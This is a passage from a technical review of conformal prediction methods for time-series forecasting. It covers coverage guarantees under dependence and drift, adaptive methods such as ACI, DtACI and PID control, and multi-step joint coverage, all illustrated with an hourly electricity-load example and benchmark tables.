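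In another synthetic test, the researchers added two unfamiliar waves to the test period and stopped updating the calibration set. Dropout combined with a band score reached the target coverage, but no score based on the quantile networks did. The test was deliberately extreme and had only 216 points, but it supports using a measure of model uncertainty when unfamiliar inputs are the main concern.

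On one solar-power series, the quantile networks' score fell from 0.36 with absolute residuals to 0.23 with the band score. On a weekly economic or business series from the M4 forecasting competition, dropout combined with the adaptive scores produced intervals with too little coverage. The rank argument holds even when the spread is uninformative, so the low coverage suggests that the relation between spread and error changed between calibration and testing. The test period was short, however, so chance may also have contributed. On pedestrian counts, where the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage varied widely across the methods.

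Schweizer and colleagues recommend first rejecting combinations with unacceptable coverage, then choosing the one with the best interval score. For a fixed forecaster, the band score is a sensible first choice because it was generally more robust than scaled residuals, which sometimes gave far too little coverage when the spread estimate was noisy.

### Why the method often works on time series

Hourly loads aren't exchangeable. Shuffling them would destroy the daily cycle, and even a good forecaster's residuals are often similar from one hour to the next. So after several large errors, the next score is more likely to rank high.

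Split conformal prediction can achieve roughly the right average coverage without full exchangeability. If the errors behave the same way throughout the record and depend less on each other the further apart they are in time, a long calibration set contains calm and volatile periods in about their usual proportions, and the 90th percentile of its errors is close to the true one. Misses still cluster in volatile periods, so the intervals can pass a test of overall coverage but fail Christoffersen's independence test.

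*Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) makes this precise with a quantity called the switch coefficient. If ten scores are numbered in time order, deleting the third to seventh leaves scores 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Deleting the fourth to eighth instead, and moving the last two to the front, gives 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. The first sequence ends with the newest score and the second with an old one. If the two sequences have nearly the same joint distribution, the newest score behaves much like a typical calibration score.

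The difference between the distributions is their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. Averaging it over every score that could end the second sequence gives the switch coefficient Ψ̄ for a gap of τ deleted scores. For a forecaster trained on entirely separate data and n calibration scores, Barber and Pananjady prove that

$$P(\text{covered})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\Big\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\Big\}$$

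A longer gap raises the first term but usually reduces the second, because scores further apart depend less on each other. If the load forecaster's scores have a stable distribution and are independent once 48 hours lie between them, the switch coefficient for that gap is zero. The loss is at most 48/1,001, or 4.8 percentage points, with 1,000 calibration hours, and at most about 0.5 points with a full year of them.

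Developers usually train a forecaster on the period just before calibration, so the first calibration scores may depend on the training data. The split version of the bound handles this by leaving some of those scores out of the analysis, although the method still uses them. With 1,000 hours, leaving out 48 scores raises the maximum loss from 4.8 to 5.5 points.

A forecaster with memory, meaning one that reads past values of the series, can produce dependent scores even if the underlying data are exchangeable, because its input windows overlap. With week-long windows, two scores 100 hours apart share some of their inputs. Barber and Pananjady also give a bound based on dependence in the data, but it adds the window length L to the gap. For L = 168, the maximum loss with 1,000 hours would be (48 + 168)/1,001, or 21.6 points, which is too large to be useful. The bound based on the scores themselves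 is better here if the forecaster has removed most of the predictable pattern.

In a simulation, Barber and Pananjady gave the method the true regression function and made each error the sum of the latest t + 1 random shocks, so errors shared shocks only if they were at most t steps apart. Across a million trials per setting, the loss of coverage grew roughly in proportion to t/n. The theory gives the same pattern, with a loss of at most 1 percentage point for t = 10 and n = 1,000.

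Oliveira and colleagues earlier proved a bound on the coverage loss that shrinks more slowly, roughly as the square root of t/n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it allows a loss of 10 points in the same example. The newer bound can't be improved by much, because Barber and Pananjady construct stable series whose coverage falls below a 90% target by at least 22% of the bound. They also prove that dependence can't raise coverage far above the target, so the intervals won't be much too wide on average.

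The simulations by Oliveira and colleagues were more encouraging than their bound. They used conformalised quantile regression with 11 past values as inputs, on series in which each value equals a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. Coverage stayed above 89% for multiples up to 0.99, then fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. In an hourly series with a multiple of 0.999, the effect of a disturbance takes about 29 days to halve. The series moves so slowly that the training and calibration periods probably include only part of its range.

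Oliveira and colleagues also tested the method on minute-by-minute returns for the euro, crude oil and a US stock index throughout 2021, with a moving calibration set of 500 minutes. Coverage over the year was slightly below 90% for all three.

### Leaving out a window instead of a calibration set

Split conformal prediction withholds data from training, which leaves little to train on when the series is short. The jackknife avoids this by refitting the model n times, each time leaving out one of the n training observations and computing its residual. The final model trains on all the data, and the n residuals determine the width of its prediction intervals.

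The jackknife can fail on time series because neighbouring observations share information. If the user leaves out Tuesday noon but keeps Tuesday at one o'clock, the later observation partly reveals the missing value. Later observations are not available for a real forecast, so the jackknife residuals are too small. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) solves this by also removing the next τ observations from training each time.

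The simulated tests used 50-dimensional series of 200 steps, in which each value shared a random shock with the next. Leaving out a window of five further observations kept coverage close to 90% for all five types of model, including a small neural network, while the plain jackknife fell short for several. Split conformal prediction also had good coverage, but its prediction regions were larger because half the data went to calibration. On real solar data, the jackknife's coverage with a nearest-neighbour model was well below 90%, and leaving out a window brought it close to 90%.

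The proof requires training to be stable, meaning that removing a block of data rarely changes the forecast error by much. Jiang and colleagues note that they can't verify this for their neural network. The method also requires refitting the model, so it can't be applied to a frozen one. For a deep forecaster that takes an hour to train, 1,000 refits would take about 42 days. The method is more realistic for a small model and a monthly series with 120 observations.

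### Stable dependence and drift

All these bounds for dependent data assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its joint distribution doesn't change over time, or at least that the scores behave as if it were. Oliveira and colleagues sketch a bound that accounts for drift, a change in the process that generates the data, by also subtracting the total variation distance between the distribution of the new case and that of a randomly chosen calibration case.

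More calibration data can reduce the loss of coverage from dependence but not remove the loss from drift. Suppose new rooftop solar panels raise the standard deviation of the load forecaster's errors from 20.9 to 30 MW. The old interval of ±34 MW then covers only about 75% of outcomes, whether the user calibrated it on six weeks or six years of earlier data.

Seasons can have the same effect. A calibration set from June and July provides little information about errors in January, even if every year follows the same pattern. Calibrating on complete years, or on similar seasons, helps when the cycle is regular. Permanent changes require updating the intervals as new outcomes arrive.

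If forecast errors are dependent but their behavior is stable over time, the test record shows runs of misses separated by long runs of hits, and the miss rate over many months returns to 10%. Under drift, the miss rate can settle at a different level or keep changing. Six weeks of hourly data may be too short to distinguish a long volatile spell from a lasting change, so the user should compare several months before concluding that the original calibration still holds.

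## Keeping coverage when the data change over time

To keep up with drift, the user can replace old scores with recent ones, adjust the intervals after seeing whether each one contained the actual value, give some past cases more weight, or predict the next error from the latest ones. All but one of these methods leave the forecaster frozen.

### Rolling calibration windows

A rolling window keeps only the latest m scores, while an expanding window keeps every score since the start. In *conformalForecast*, which presents an R package, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) warn against confusing the window of scores with the data used to fit the forecaster. A score can enter the window only when its outcome is known, so at noon the newest day-ahead score belongs to the forecast issued at noon yesterday.

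A shorter window adapts faster, but its coverage varies more by chance. In the solar-panel example, the correct 90% interval widens from ± 34 to ± 49 MW. With a 1,000-hour window, the interval has reached only ± 42 MW after three weeks and covers 84% of outcomes. A 200-hour window adapts fully in just over eight days, but the standard deviation of its coverage is 2 percentage points if the errors are independent and 6 points with the strong autocorrelation used earlier. Both figures are about twice those for the 1,000-hour window.

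A whole number of weeks is a sensible window length for hourly load because each window then contains every hour of the week equally often. The user can replay the past year with windows of two, four and eight weeks and compare the Winkler scores.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A rolling window reacts to the size of recent errors but takes no account of whether the intervals have actually been covering the outcomes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added that feedback. Their method, ACI, takes the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, where αₜ is a working error rate that changes after every outcome:

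$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. A miss lowers the working error rate, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises that rate slightly.

With a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss moves the working error rate from 0.10 to 0.055, and a hit moves it to 0.105. For the load forecaster, one miss widens the interval from ± 34 to ± 40 MW, and a second widens it to ± 54 MW. A third takes the working error rate to −0.035, which requires a rank higher than any score has, so the next interval is infinite. Each hit adds back 0.005, so the interval stays infinite for eight hours.

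The method has a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. If ē is the share of misses over T steps, then

$$|\bar e-\alpha|\le\frac{1}{\gamma T}\Big(\gamma+\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)\Big)$$

The proof has two parts. First, the working error rate can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite, so the outcome is certain to be a hit and the rate rises. Above 1 the interval is empty, so the outcome is a miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Second, adding up all the updates gives

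$$\bar e-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The numerator is bounded, so the gap shrinks as T grows. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.95/50, or 1.9 percentage points. With γ = 0.005, the bound rises to 18.1 points, and lowering it to 1.9 points would take about 13 months of hourly outcomes.

Small steps are still often better, because large ones make the interval widths erratic. Even if the calibration scores are exactly right and the errors are independent, the working error rate varies around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when γ is 0.05, and 1.5 when γ is 0.005. Large steps adapt faster. If the solar panels arrive while the calibration scores still describe the old errors, the working error rate has to fall to about 0.018. It gets halfway there in about three days with the smaller step and seven hours with the larger one.

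Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005. In theory, the best step is proportional to the square root of how fast the ideal working error rate changes, so if that rate changes four times as fast, the step should be twice as large. They tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a classical forecasting model and a rolling window of 1,250 trading days. They present four stocks in detail, chosen because the rolling window alone failed on them. Its coverage over two-year periods moved far from 90%, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on these four stocks stayed within the range expected from random misses, and ACI also did well on the other eight.

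### What the long-run bound leaves out

Huang and Qiu point out that a method could have exactly 90% coverage and satisfy the bound by issuing infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones the other 10%, though these intervals would be useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of data.

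A less extreme version of the problem can occur in practice when the working error rate swings between too high and too low and the errors cancel out. Huang and Qiu therefore also consider the mean absolute coverage error, which is the average gap between the target coverage and each interval's true probability of containing the outcome. In the extreme example, the gap is 10 percentage points for the infinite intervals and 90 for the empty ones, so the mean is 18. The true probabilities are unknown, so a user can only approximate this measure with coverage over short periods.

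### When no single step size is right

A step size that works in a calm year may be too small for a turbulent one. AgACI, from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and takes a weighted average of their interval limits. It sets the weights separately for the lower and upper limits, based on each copy's past pinball loss. An infinite limit would make the average infinite, so AgACI first replaces it with a value the user sets.

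Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, proposed a version called DtACI that adapts faster. It runs eight copies with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the last, and averages their working error rates. After each outcome, copy i's weight changes from w to

$$(1-\sigma)\,w_i e^{-\eta \ell_i}+\frac{\sigma}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}w_j e^{-\eta \ell_j}$$

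where ℓ is that copy's latest pinball loss. The second term gives every copy a small share of the total weight, so one that has done badly for months can recover quickly. The method replaces one setting with two, but these are easier to choose. For a 90% target and a focus on periods of about 500 steps, the recommended values are σ = 0.001 and η ≈ 2.8.

In simulations, AgACI and DtACI performed almost equally under smooth drift, and AgACI was slightly better when nothing changed. When the jumps in the data became twenty times as large and later shrank again, DtACI adjusted both times. AgACI was slow to enlarge its average step and never reduced it, because it gives old and recent losses similar importance. DtACI's long-run coverage can be slightly off target, but Gibbs and Candès found the bias too small to matter in any of their examples.

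### Controlling the width directly

ACI can jump to an infinite interval because it adjusts a rank among past scores. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts the threshold q, the distance from the forecast to each limit:

$$q_{t+1}=g_t+\eta(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha)+r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\mathrm{err}_i-\alpha)\right)$$

The name comes from the proportional, integral and derivative terms of industrial controllers, which correspond to three parts of the method:

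- **Tracking** sets g to the current threshold and corrects it after each outcome. According to *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), the step is in practice a multiple of the range of recent scores. If that range is 80 MW and the multiple is 0.05, a miss adds 3.6 MW to each side and a hit removes 0.4 MW. Three misses in a row widen the load interval from ± 34 to ± 45 MW.
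- **Error integration** responds to the total excess of misses so far. After 130 misses in 1,000 hours instead of 100, it keeps the intervals wider until later hits make up the difference.
- **Scorecasting** replaces g with a forecast of the next score. It can widen the intervals before a weekday evening peak instead of after the first miss.

The intervals can still become infinite. The usual integration function is a tangent, which *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) sets to infinity once the accumulated excess passes a limit. The method also has several settings to tune. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers, as AgACI and DtACI do with copies of ACI, so the user doesn't have to pick one.

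### Steps that shrink, and misses of different sizes

With a fixed step, the threshold never converges. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that, even on independent data from one distribution, the fixed-step method keeps returning empty or all-inclusive intervals however long it runs. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the correct value on such data and still has a long-run coverage bound on arbitrary data. However, smaller steps make the method respond more slowly to late changes. If the step shrank in proportion to 1/√t, after a year of hourly updates it would be about a ninetieth of its initial size. When the process is known to have changed, it is better to restart the schedule.

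The updates so far treat a miss by 1 MW and a miss by 100 MW alike. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* addresses this with a method called ECI, which replaces the abrupt switch between hit and miss with a smooth curve f. If s is the new score, the resulting update is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\big[\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha+(s_t-q_t)\,f'(s_t-q_t)\big],\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{1+c\,e^{-x}}$$

Differentiating the smoothed loss gives a plus sign on the last term. Huang and Qiu's appendix has a minus sign there, which would make the interval widen less after a larger miss.

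As a side effect, the extra term narrows the intervals on average, because most outcomes are hits, for which s − q is negative. With the load forecaster's errors in units of 100 MW and c = 1, small steps would lead to about 86% coverage instead of 90%. With c = 0.2, coverage would be between 87% and 88%. This may explain why Huang and Qiu missed their target with the original c = 1 and switched to 0.2. The effect of c depends on the units of the series, so anyone using ECI should tune c on past data.

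### Giving some past cases more weight

A rolling window gives each score a weight of either one or zero. Barber and colleagues (2023) allowed anything in between. As Wang and Girolimetto describe the method, each calibration score gets a weight between 0 and 1, and an extra score of +∞, standing for the unknown new case, gets a weight of 1. The user scales the weights to add up to one and takes the weighted 90% quantile. For weights fixed in advance, coverage satisfies

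$$P(\text{covered})\ge 1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}\big(R,R^{(i)}\big)$$

where w̃ is a scaled weight, R is the sequence of scores, and R with superscript (i) is the same sequence after swapping the newest score with score i. The total variation distance between them is zero for exchangeable data. Under drift it is larger for scores from a different regime, so giving those scores less weight reduces the possible loss.

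Suppose each hour's weight is 0.99 times that of the next. A hundred hours after the solar panels arrive, about 37% of the weight is still on older scores, and the intervals cover 86% of outcomes, compared with 77% for an unweighted window of 1,000 hours. However, the weighted scores are only as informative as about 200 equally weighted ones, so the interval width is estimated less precisely. A factor of 0.9 is too low, because the infinite score then holds at least 10% of the total weight and every 90% interval is infinite.

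Older cases may be more relevant than recent ones. On the first day of a heatwave, for example, scores from last summer's heatwave may be more useful than last week's. HopCPT (Auer and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to errors made under similar conditions, using a Hopfield network, a type of memory that retrieves similar past cases. KOWCPI (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) compares the latest run of residuals with earlier runs using a kernel, a function that measures similarity. These weights depend on the data, so the bound for fixed weights doesn't apply directly.

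*Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recovers a long-run guarantee by adding ACI's update to similarity weights. Its method, AFOCP, compares the network's current hidden values with those of the latest L cases. It learns the comparison by predicting each new score from a weighted average of past scores. It also replaces the ordinary residual with a feature-space score, the smallest change in the hidden values that would have made the network output the observed outcome.

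Feature-space scores don't change the interval if the final layer is linear and produces one number. The smallest feature change that corrects the forecast is then the absolute residual divided by the length of the weight vector. Converting back to megawatts multiplies by that length again, which gives the same interval as using the absolute residuals directly. Any improvement requires splitting the network before a nonlinear layer or treating several outputs together. Zhu and colleagues used a two-layer nonlinear head.

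They report intervals up to 88% shorter than ACI's at the target coverage, on one synthetic and four real datasets. The conditions suited the method, which could benefit from recognising which regime a case came from. In the air-quality data, they switched the target between two kinds of particle every 40 to 80 steps. Lengthening the window helped until L reached 80, the length of the longest regime, and made little difference after that. The networks were small, and each dataset had at most 300 test points. In Huang and Qiu's tests on larger forecasters, a related method that combines feature-space scores with similarity weights covered between 84.8% and 92.4% of outcomes, depending on the dataset.

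### Modelling the residuals

If the last forecast was 30 MW too low, the next one will probably be too low as well. SPCI, which Xu and Xie introduced in 2023, uses this pattern. As Sabashvili explains, it fits a quantile regression that predicts the next residual's quantiles from recent residuals. It then divides the allowed misses between values above and below the interval to make the interval as short as possible.

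Suppose the load errors have a correlation of 0.8 from one hour to the next. After an error of 30 MW, the next error has a mean of 24 MW and a standard deviation of 12.5 MW. The 90% interval then runs from 3 to 45 MW above the forecast, about 40% shorter than ± 34 MW. For a forecast 24 hours ahead, the correlation falls to 0.8²⁴, or less than 0.01, so the latest error no longer narrows the interval. SPCI needs only the forecasts and outcomes, but its coverage is approximate and depends on an accurate quantile model.

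EnbPI, an earlier method by the same researchers, doesn't need a held-out calibration set. The developer trains B copies of the model on bootstrap samples, which are random draws with replacement from the training data. Each observation is missing from about 37% of the samples, so if there are 30 copies, about 11 weren't trained on it. EnbPI averages those copies' forecasts of the observation and uses the error as a calibration score. New errors replace old ones as outcomes arrive. The approximate coverage guarantee assumes that the errors' distribution doesn't change, that the dependence between errors fades quickly as the time between them grows, and that the forecasts approach the true relationship as data accumulate.

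EnbPI is the exception to leaving the forecaster unchanged, because it requires retrained copies. A user with a frozen network may not have the training data or code to make them, and averaging 30 copies would change the approved point forecast. The user could keep only the moving set of residuals, but that is an ordinary rolling window. Both methods fell short of 90% coverage in Sabashvili's benchmark, which used a classical forecasting model.

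### Results on deep forecasters

Huang and Qiu compared most of these approaches on the three forecasters and 12 datasets from their dropout test, with the same 96-step horizon and 90% coverage target. The table gives averages over the three forecasters for two Californian traffic datasets and includes FFDCI, Huang and Qiu's own feature-based method.

| Method | PEMS03: coverage | Worst variable | Mean length | PEMS07: coverage | Worst variable | Mean length |
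|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, no updates | 85.3% | 46.5% | 1.128 | 90.2% | 27.6% | 1.166 |
| SPCI | 88.7% | 82.0% | 1.246 | 88.3% | 73.8% | 1.190 |
| ACI | 87.7% | 84.5% | 1.512 | 88.5% | 80.4% | 1.285 |
| PID | 89.4% | 84.7% | 1.325 | 90.3% | 82.6% | 1.195 |
| ECI | 87.7% | 80.9% | 1.221 | 89.1% | 77.7% | 1.136 |
| FFDCI | 88.7% | 82.0% | 1.179 | 89.6% | 80.5% | 1.075 |

The best evidence for updating comes from PEMS07. Without updating, average coverage was almost exactly on target, but the intervals for the worst variable contained only 27.6% of outcomes. PID raised this to 82.6% and made the intervals 2.5% wider on average.

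PID was also the most reliable across all 12 datasets, with coverage between 89.3% and 91.2%. Conformal prediction without updates ranged from 85.3% to 94.3%, SPCI from 86.2% to 89.8%, and ECI from 87.7% to 92.3%. ACI covered only 86.6% on the weather data, despite its long-run bound, which is for forecasts one step ahead. Wang and Girolimetto note that nobody has established a bound for the version with late outcomes. FFDCI's intervals were usually shorter than PID's, with slightly lower coverage, but it requires access to the hidden values.

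A method's ranking can also change with the horizon. Wang and Girolimetto calibrated the Australian market operator's electricity price forecasts for New South Wales in April 2026, using the latest 192 errors. All methods covered between 88% and 92% of outcomes. Fifteen minutes ahead, PID's intervals were on average 26 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour wide, compared with 38 for both an unweighted rolling window and ACI. An hour ahead, PID's were the widest, at 81 dollars, compared with 68 for the rolling window and 74 for ACI. PID used a naive forecast of the next error, which probably became less useful as the horizon grew. Over all horizons, recency weights with a decay of 0.99 gave intervals 12% wider than the unweighted window's at the same coverage.

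### Settings and warning signs

For hourly data, an ACI step of 0.005 with a calibration window of four to six weeks is a reasonable start. If the step is too large, interval widths jump after every miss and infinite intervals become common. If it is too small, coverage stays on one side of the target for weeks while the working error rate drifts slowly in one direction. DtACI is worth the small extra effort when the record contains both calm and turbulent periods. If the calibration window is too short, widths change suddenly when a single large score enters or leaves it, even if the working error rate has barely moved.

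The user should also decide in advance what to issue instead of an infinite interval. For the load forecaster, the range from zero to the grid's maximum capacity is suitable because it always contains the outcome, so the proof of the long-run bound still holds.

**Late outcomes.** The outcome of a 24-hour-ahead forecast is known only a day later. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) therefore runs a separate update for each horizon, based on the interval issued that many steps earlier. The delay can cause overcorrection. If the solar panels raise the miss rate to 25%, a day of forecasts will already have been issued before the first correction can take effect. With a step of 0.05, those 24 outcomes lower the working error rate by 0.18 on average, enough to make the interval infinite, while a step of 0.005 lowers it by 0.018. Overcorrection appears as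 a cluster of misses followed, about one horizon later, by intervals that are far too wide. Delay also weakens the guarantee. In Huang and Qiu's bound for their own update, a 24-step delay adds 5 percentage points to the possible error over 1,000 hours.

A sudden break, such as the closure of a large factory, may lower the load by 50 MW overnight. Nearly all the misses then fall below the interval. An interval that is symmetric around the old forecast has to widen to ±77 MW to recover 90% coverage, whereas subtracting 50 MW from the forecast would bring it back to ±34 MW. If the forecast must not change, signed residuals can shift the interval instead. A user who knows the date of the break can also discard earlier scores, as long as at least nine new ones are available for a 90% interval.

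A temporary disruption needs the opposite response. With a step of 0.005, ten extra misses over a public holiday lower the working error rate by 0.045, and undoing this takes 90 hits, or almost four days. Unusually high coverage in the days after a holiday is the sign of this problem. The user can avoid it by leaving such days out of the updates and giving them their own wider intervals, provided that the rule is set beforehand.

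Correct coverage can also hide a forecasting model that is getting worse. Gibbs and Candès (2022) note that when the model stays fixed while the process drifts, the model's errors grow and so do the prediction sets. If the average width rises month after month while coverage holds at 90%, the intervals are working but the model needs retraining.

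## Intervals for forecasts many steps ahead

For a day-ahead load forecast of 24 hourly values, "90% coverage" can mean pointwise or joint coverage. Pointwise coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, computed separately for each hour ahead. Joint coverage is the share of forecasts for which all 24 outcomes fall inside their intervals.

Hourly intervals with 90% pointwise coverage can have a much lower probability of containing the whole day's load. If misses at different hours were independent, that probability would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Misses usually cluster, which raises it. In the earlier example, where the chance of a miss is only 2% after a hit, it is 0.9 × 0.98²³, or about 57%. In both cases, an average of 2.4 hours a day fall outside the intervals, but with clustering they fall on fewer days.

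An operator who buys standby power separately for each hour needs pointwise coverage. Joint coverage matters when a single bad hour can make the whole plan fail, for example when a factory has to stay below a contracted maximum load all day.

### Why each horizon needs its own calibration

Suppose the load's deviation from its usual daily pattern is 0.8 times the previous hour's deviation plus a new random shock ε with a standard deviation of 12.5 MW. Even an ideal forecaster can't know the shocks that come after the forecast. Its error h hours ahead, for a forecast issued at time t, is

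$$e_{t+h\mid t}=\varepsilon_{t+h}+0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+0.8^{\,h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The standard deviation of the forecast errors is 12.5 MW one hour ahead, 16.0 MW two hours ahead and 20.8 MW a day ahead, so the correct 90% intervals are ± 21, ± 26 and ± 34 MW. If the user pooled the errors from all 24 horizons, every interval would be about ± 33 MW, which is 60% wider than necessary one hour ahead. Horizon-specific calibration avoids this by ranking the errors at each horizon separately.

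The formula also shows why errors at long horizons are correlated. Day-ahead forecasts issued at noon and at one o'clock share 23 of their 24 unknown shocks, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Errors within one forecast are also correlated, because each equals a new shock plus 0.8 times the previous hour's error. If the load at five o'clock turns out 30 MW above the forecast, the same forecast will probably be about 24 MW too low at six.

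### AcMCP and late feedback

Wang and Hyndman use this structure in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*. Their method, autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP), extends the PID controller, which adjusts the interval limits after each outcome. It treats the upper and lower limits separately, with a target miss rate α of 5% for each:

$$q_{t+h\mid t}=q^{P}_{t+h\mid t}+r_t\Big(\sum_{i=h+1}^{t}(\mathrm{err}_{i\mid i-h}-\alpha)\Big)+\tilde s_{t+h\mid t}$$

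Here q is the distance from the forecast to the limit. The first two terms are the controller's usual responses to the latest miss or hit and to the total excess of misses. They rely on old information, because the newest outcome belongs to a forecast issued h steps earlier. The last term predicts the new error by averaging the predictions of a moving-average model of past errors at the same horizon and a regression on the errors at shorter horizons from the same forecast. Those shorter-horizon errors are still unknown, so AcMCP predicts them first.

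Wang and Hyndman prove a coverage bound that holds however the data change and however poor the error predictions are. For forecasts h steps ahead, the delay in observing outcomes adds at most h/n to the gap between each limit's measured and intended miss rates over n forecasts. For hourly forecasts with h = 24, that is at most 2.4 percentage points over 1,000 hours and 0.3 over a year. The bound applies to each horizon separately and does not extend to joint coverage across horizons.

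At horizon h, an ideal forecaster's errors are correlated only up to h − 1 steps apart. The newest known error is h steps old, so it is uncorrelated with the error being predicted. The moving-average model then predicts little more than the average recent error. AcMCP should therefore help mainly when the forecaster has a bias it could have avoided.

AcMCP's test results are mixed. On daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, its intervals were 19% narrower three days ahead and 22% narrower seven days ahead than those of a PID controller with a generic error forecast. Wang and Hyndman also tested a neural network with one hidden layer on simulated data, up to three steps ahead. AcMCP and PID kept coverage close to 90% in most periods, with less fluctuation than simpler methods, but their intervals were wider and more variable.

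Tuning ACI's step size removed much of AcMCP's advantage, although the tuning used the test data, which favours ACI. For monthly restaurant spending 11 months ahead, AcMCP covered 88.7% of outcomes and ACI covered 85.7%, but AcMCP's intervals were 43% wider. If errors were normally distributed, intervals would need to be only about 8% wider to gain that much coverage.

In the electricity-price test by Wang and Girolimetto, AcMCP had the narrowest intervals for forecasts one hour ahead, at 60 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour compared with 68 for ordinary split conformal prediction. Split conformal prediction still had the better Winkler score, 118 against 121, because AcMCP's larger penalty for misses outweighed its narrower intervals.

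### Covering the whole path

The simplest joint method divides the allowed error equally among the steps. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) proposed this for recurrent networks under the name CF-RNN. For H steps and a joint target of 1 − α, each step gets an ordinary conformal interval with a target of 1 − α/H. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances of a miss at each step, which is H × α/H = α. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that this Bonferroni correction needs no assumption about how the time steps depend on each other.

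CF-RNN assumes that whole series, such as the records of different patients, are exchangeable, and it needs many of them. For 24 steps and a joint coverage target of 90%, each step's interval must reach 99.58% coverage, which requires at least 239 calibration series if the interval is to be finite. A grid operator with only one load record could treat each day as a series and use about eight months of data, but neighbouring days are not exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee would be only approximate.

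If the load forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 20.9 MW at every hour, CF-RNN would widen the intervals from ± 34 to ± 60 MW. With independent errors, joint coverage would be 90.5%, so most of that width is necessary. If all 24 errors always rose and fell together, ± 34 MW would be enough. Methods that learn the dependence between errors can therefore give narrower intervals when the errors are strongly related.

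Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, learn it with a copula, a function that gives the probability of several variables all staying below chosen percentiles. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the calibration series into two halves.
2. Use the first half to convert the size of each error into a percentile for its time step.
3. In the second half, search for a set of percentiles, one per step, such that at least 90% of the series stay below all of them. Among the possible sets, prefer the one with the smallest sum.
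4. Convert those percentiles back into interval widths.

For a two-step forecast with independent errors, each interval needs 94.9% coverage for both to contain the true values 90% of the time. CF-RNN uses 95% for each of the two intervals regardless of how the errors are related, while the copula method can use 90% if the errors move together perfectly.

Sun and Yu predicted vehicles' positions 30 steps ahead, with a coverage target of 90%. CF-RNN's prediction regions covered 98.8% of paths, while the copula method's covered 90.2% and were about a third as large. In their 50-day forecasts of COVID-19 cases in UK regions, with only 100 calibration series, the copula method fell below its target in one of three runs.

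Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, optimise the shape of the region instead. Using half the calibration series, they find a radius r for each time step so that the intervals contain the required share of whole series and the radii have the smallest possible sum. Each series in the other half then gets a single score:

$$R=\max_{t}\big(|e_t|-r_t\big)$$

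The method adds the conformal quantile of these scores to every radius. For example, if the quantile is 3 MW and the radii are 40 MW for the first hour and 60 MW for the last, the intervals are ±43 MW and ±63 MW. Each series contributes one score, so the usual rank argument applies. Nine series in the second half are enough for a finite 90% region.

The table gives joint coverage and total region size at a 90% target, averaged over 50 random splits of the calibration and test series. All the forecasters were recurrent networks. The particle paths (25 steps) and drone paths (10 steps) are simulated, and the COVID-19 forecasts have 50 steps. "Learned weights" is an earlier optimisation method by Cleaveland and colleagues.

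| Method | Particles: coverage | Size | Drone: coverage | Size | COVID-19: coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 42.7% | 2.36 | 82.6% | 6.76 | 15.6% | 8.6 |
| CF-RNN | 95.0% | 6.08 | 100.0% | 14.27 | 92.8% | 165.4 |
| Copula calibration | 90.0% | 5.43 | 91.5% | 10.79 | 77.1% | 104.9 |
| Learned weights | 90.5% | 5.07 | 89.9% | 9.20 | 91.4% | 160.9 |
| Optimised shapes | 90.6% | 4.43 | 90.2% | 8.59 | 91.4% | 133.4 |

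Optimised shapes gave the smallest regions among the methods that reached the target. On the particle data, optimising the shapes took about 0.1 seconds, while computing the learned weights often reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The copula method's coverage is low on the COVID-19 data, probably because the method chooses 50 percentiles and checks their coverage on the same 80 series. With so many percentiles to adjust, it can choose a set that fits those series much better than new ones.

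CF-RNN's COVID-19 result also needs caution. Its coverage and region size were identical at targets of 85%, 90% and 95%. With 50 forecast steps, finite intervals require at least 333 calibration series even at the 85% target, and there were only 160. The correct intervals were therefore infinite, and the software probably returned the largest observed error instead.

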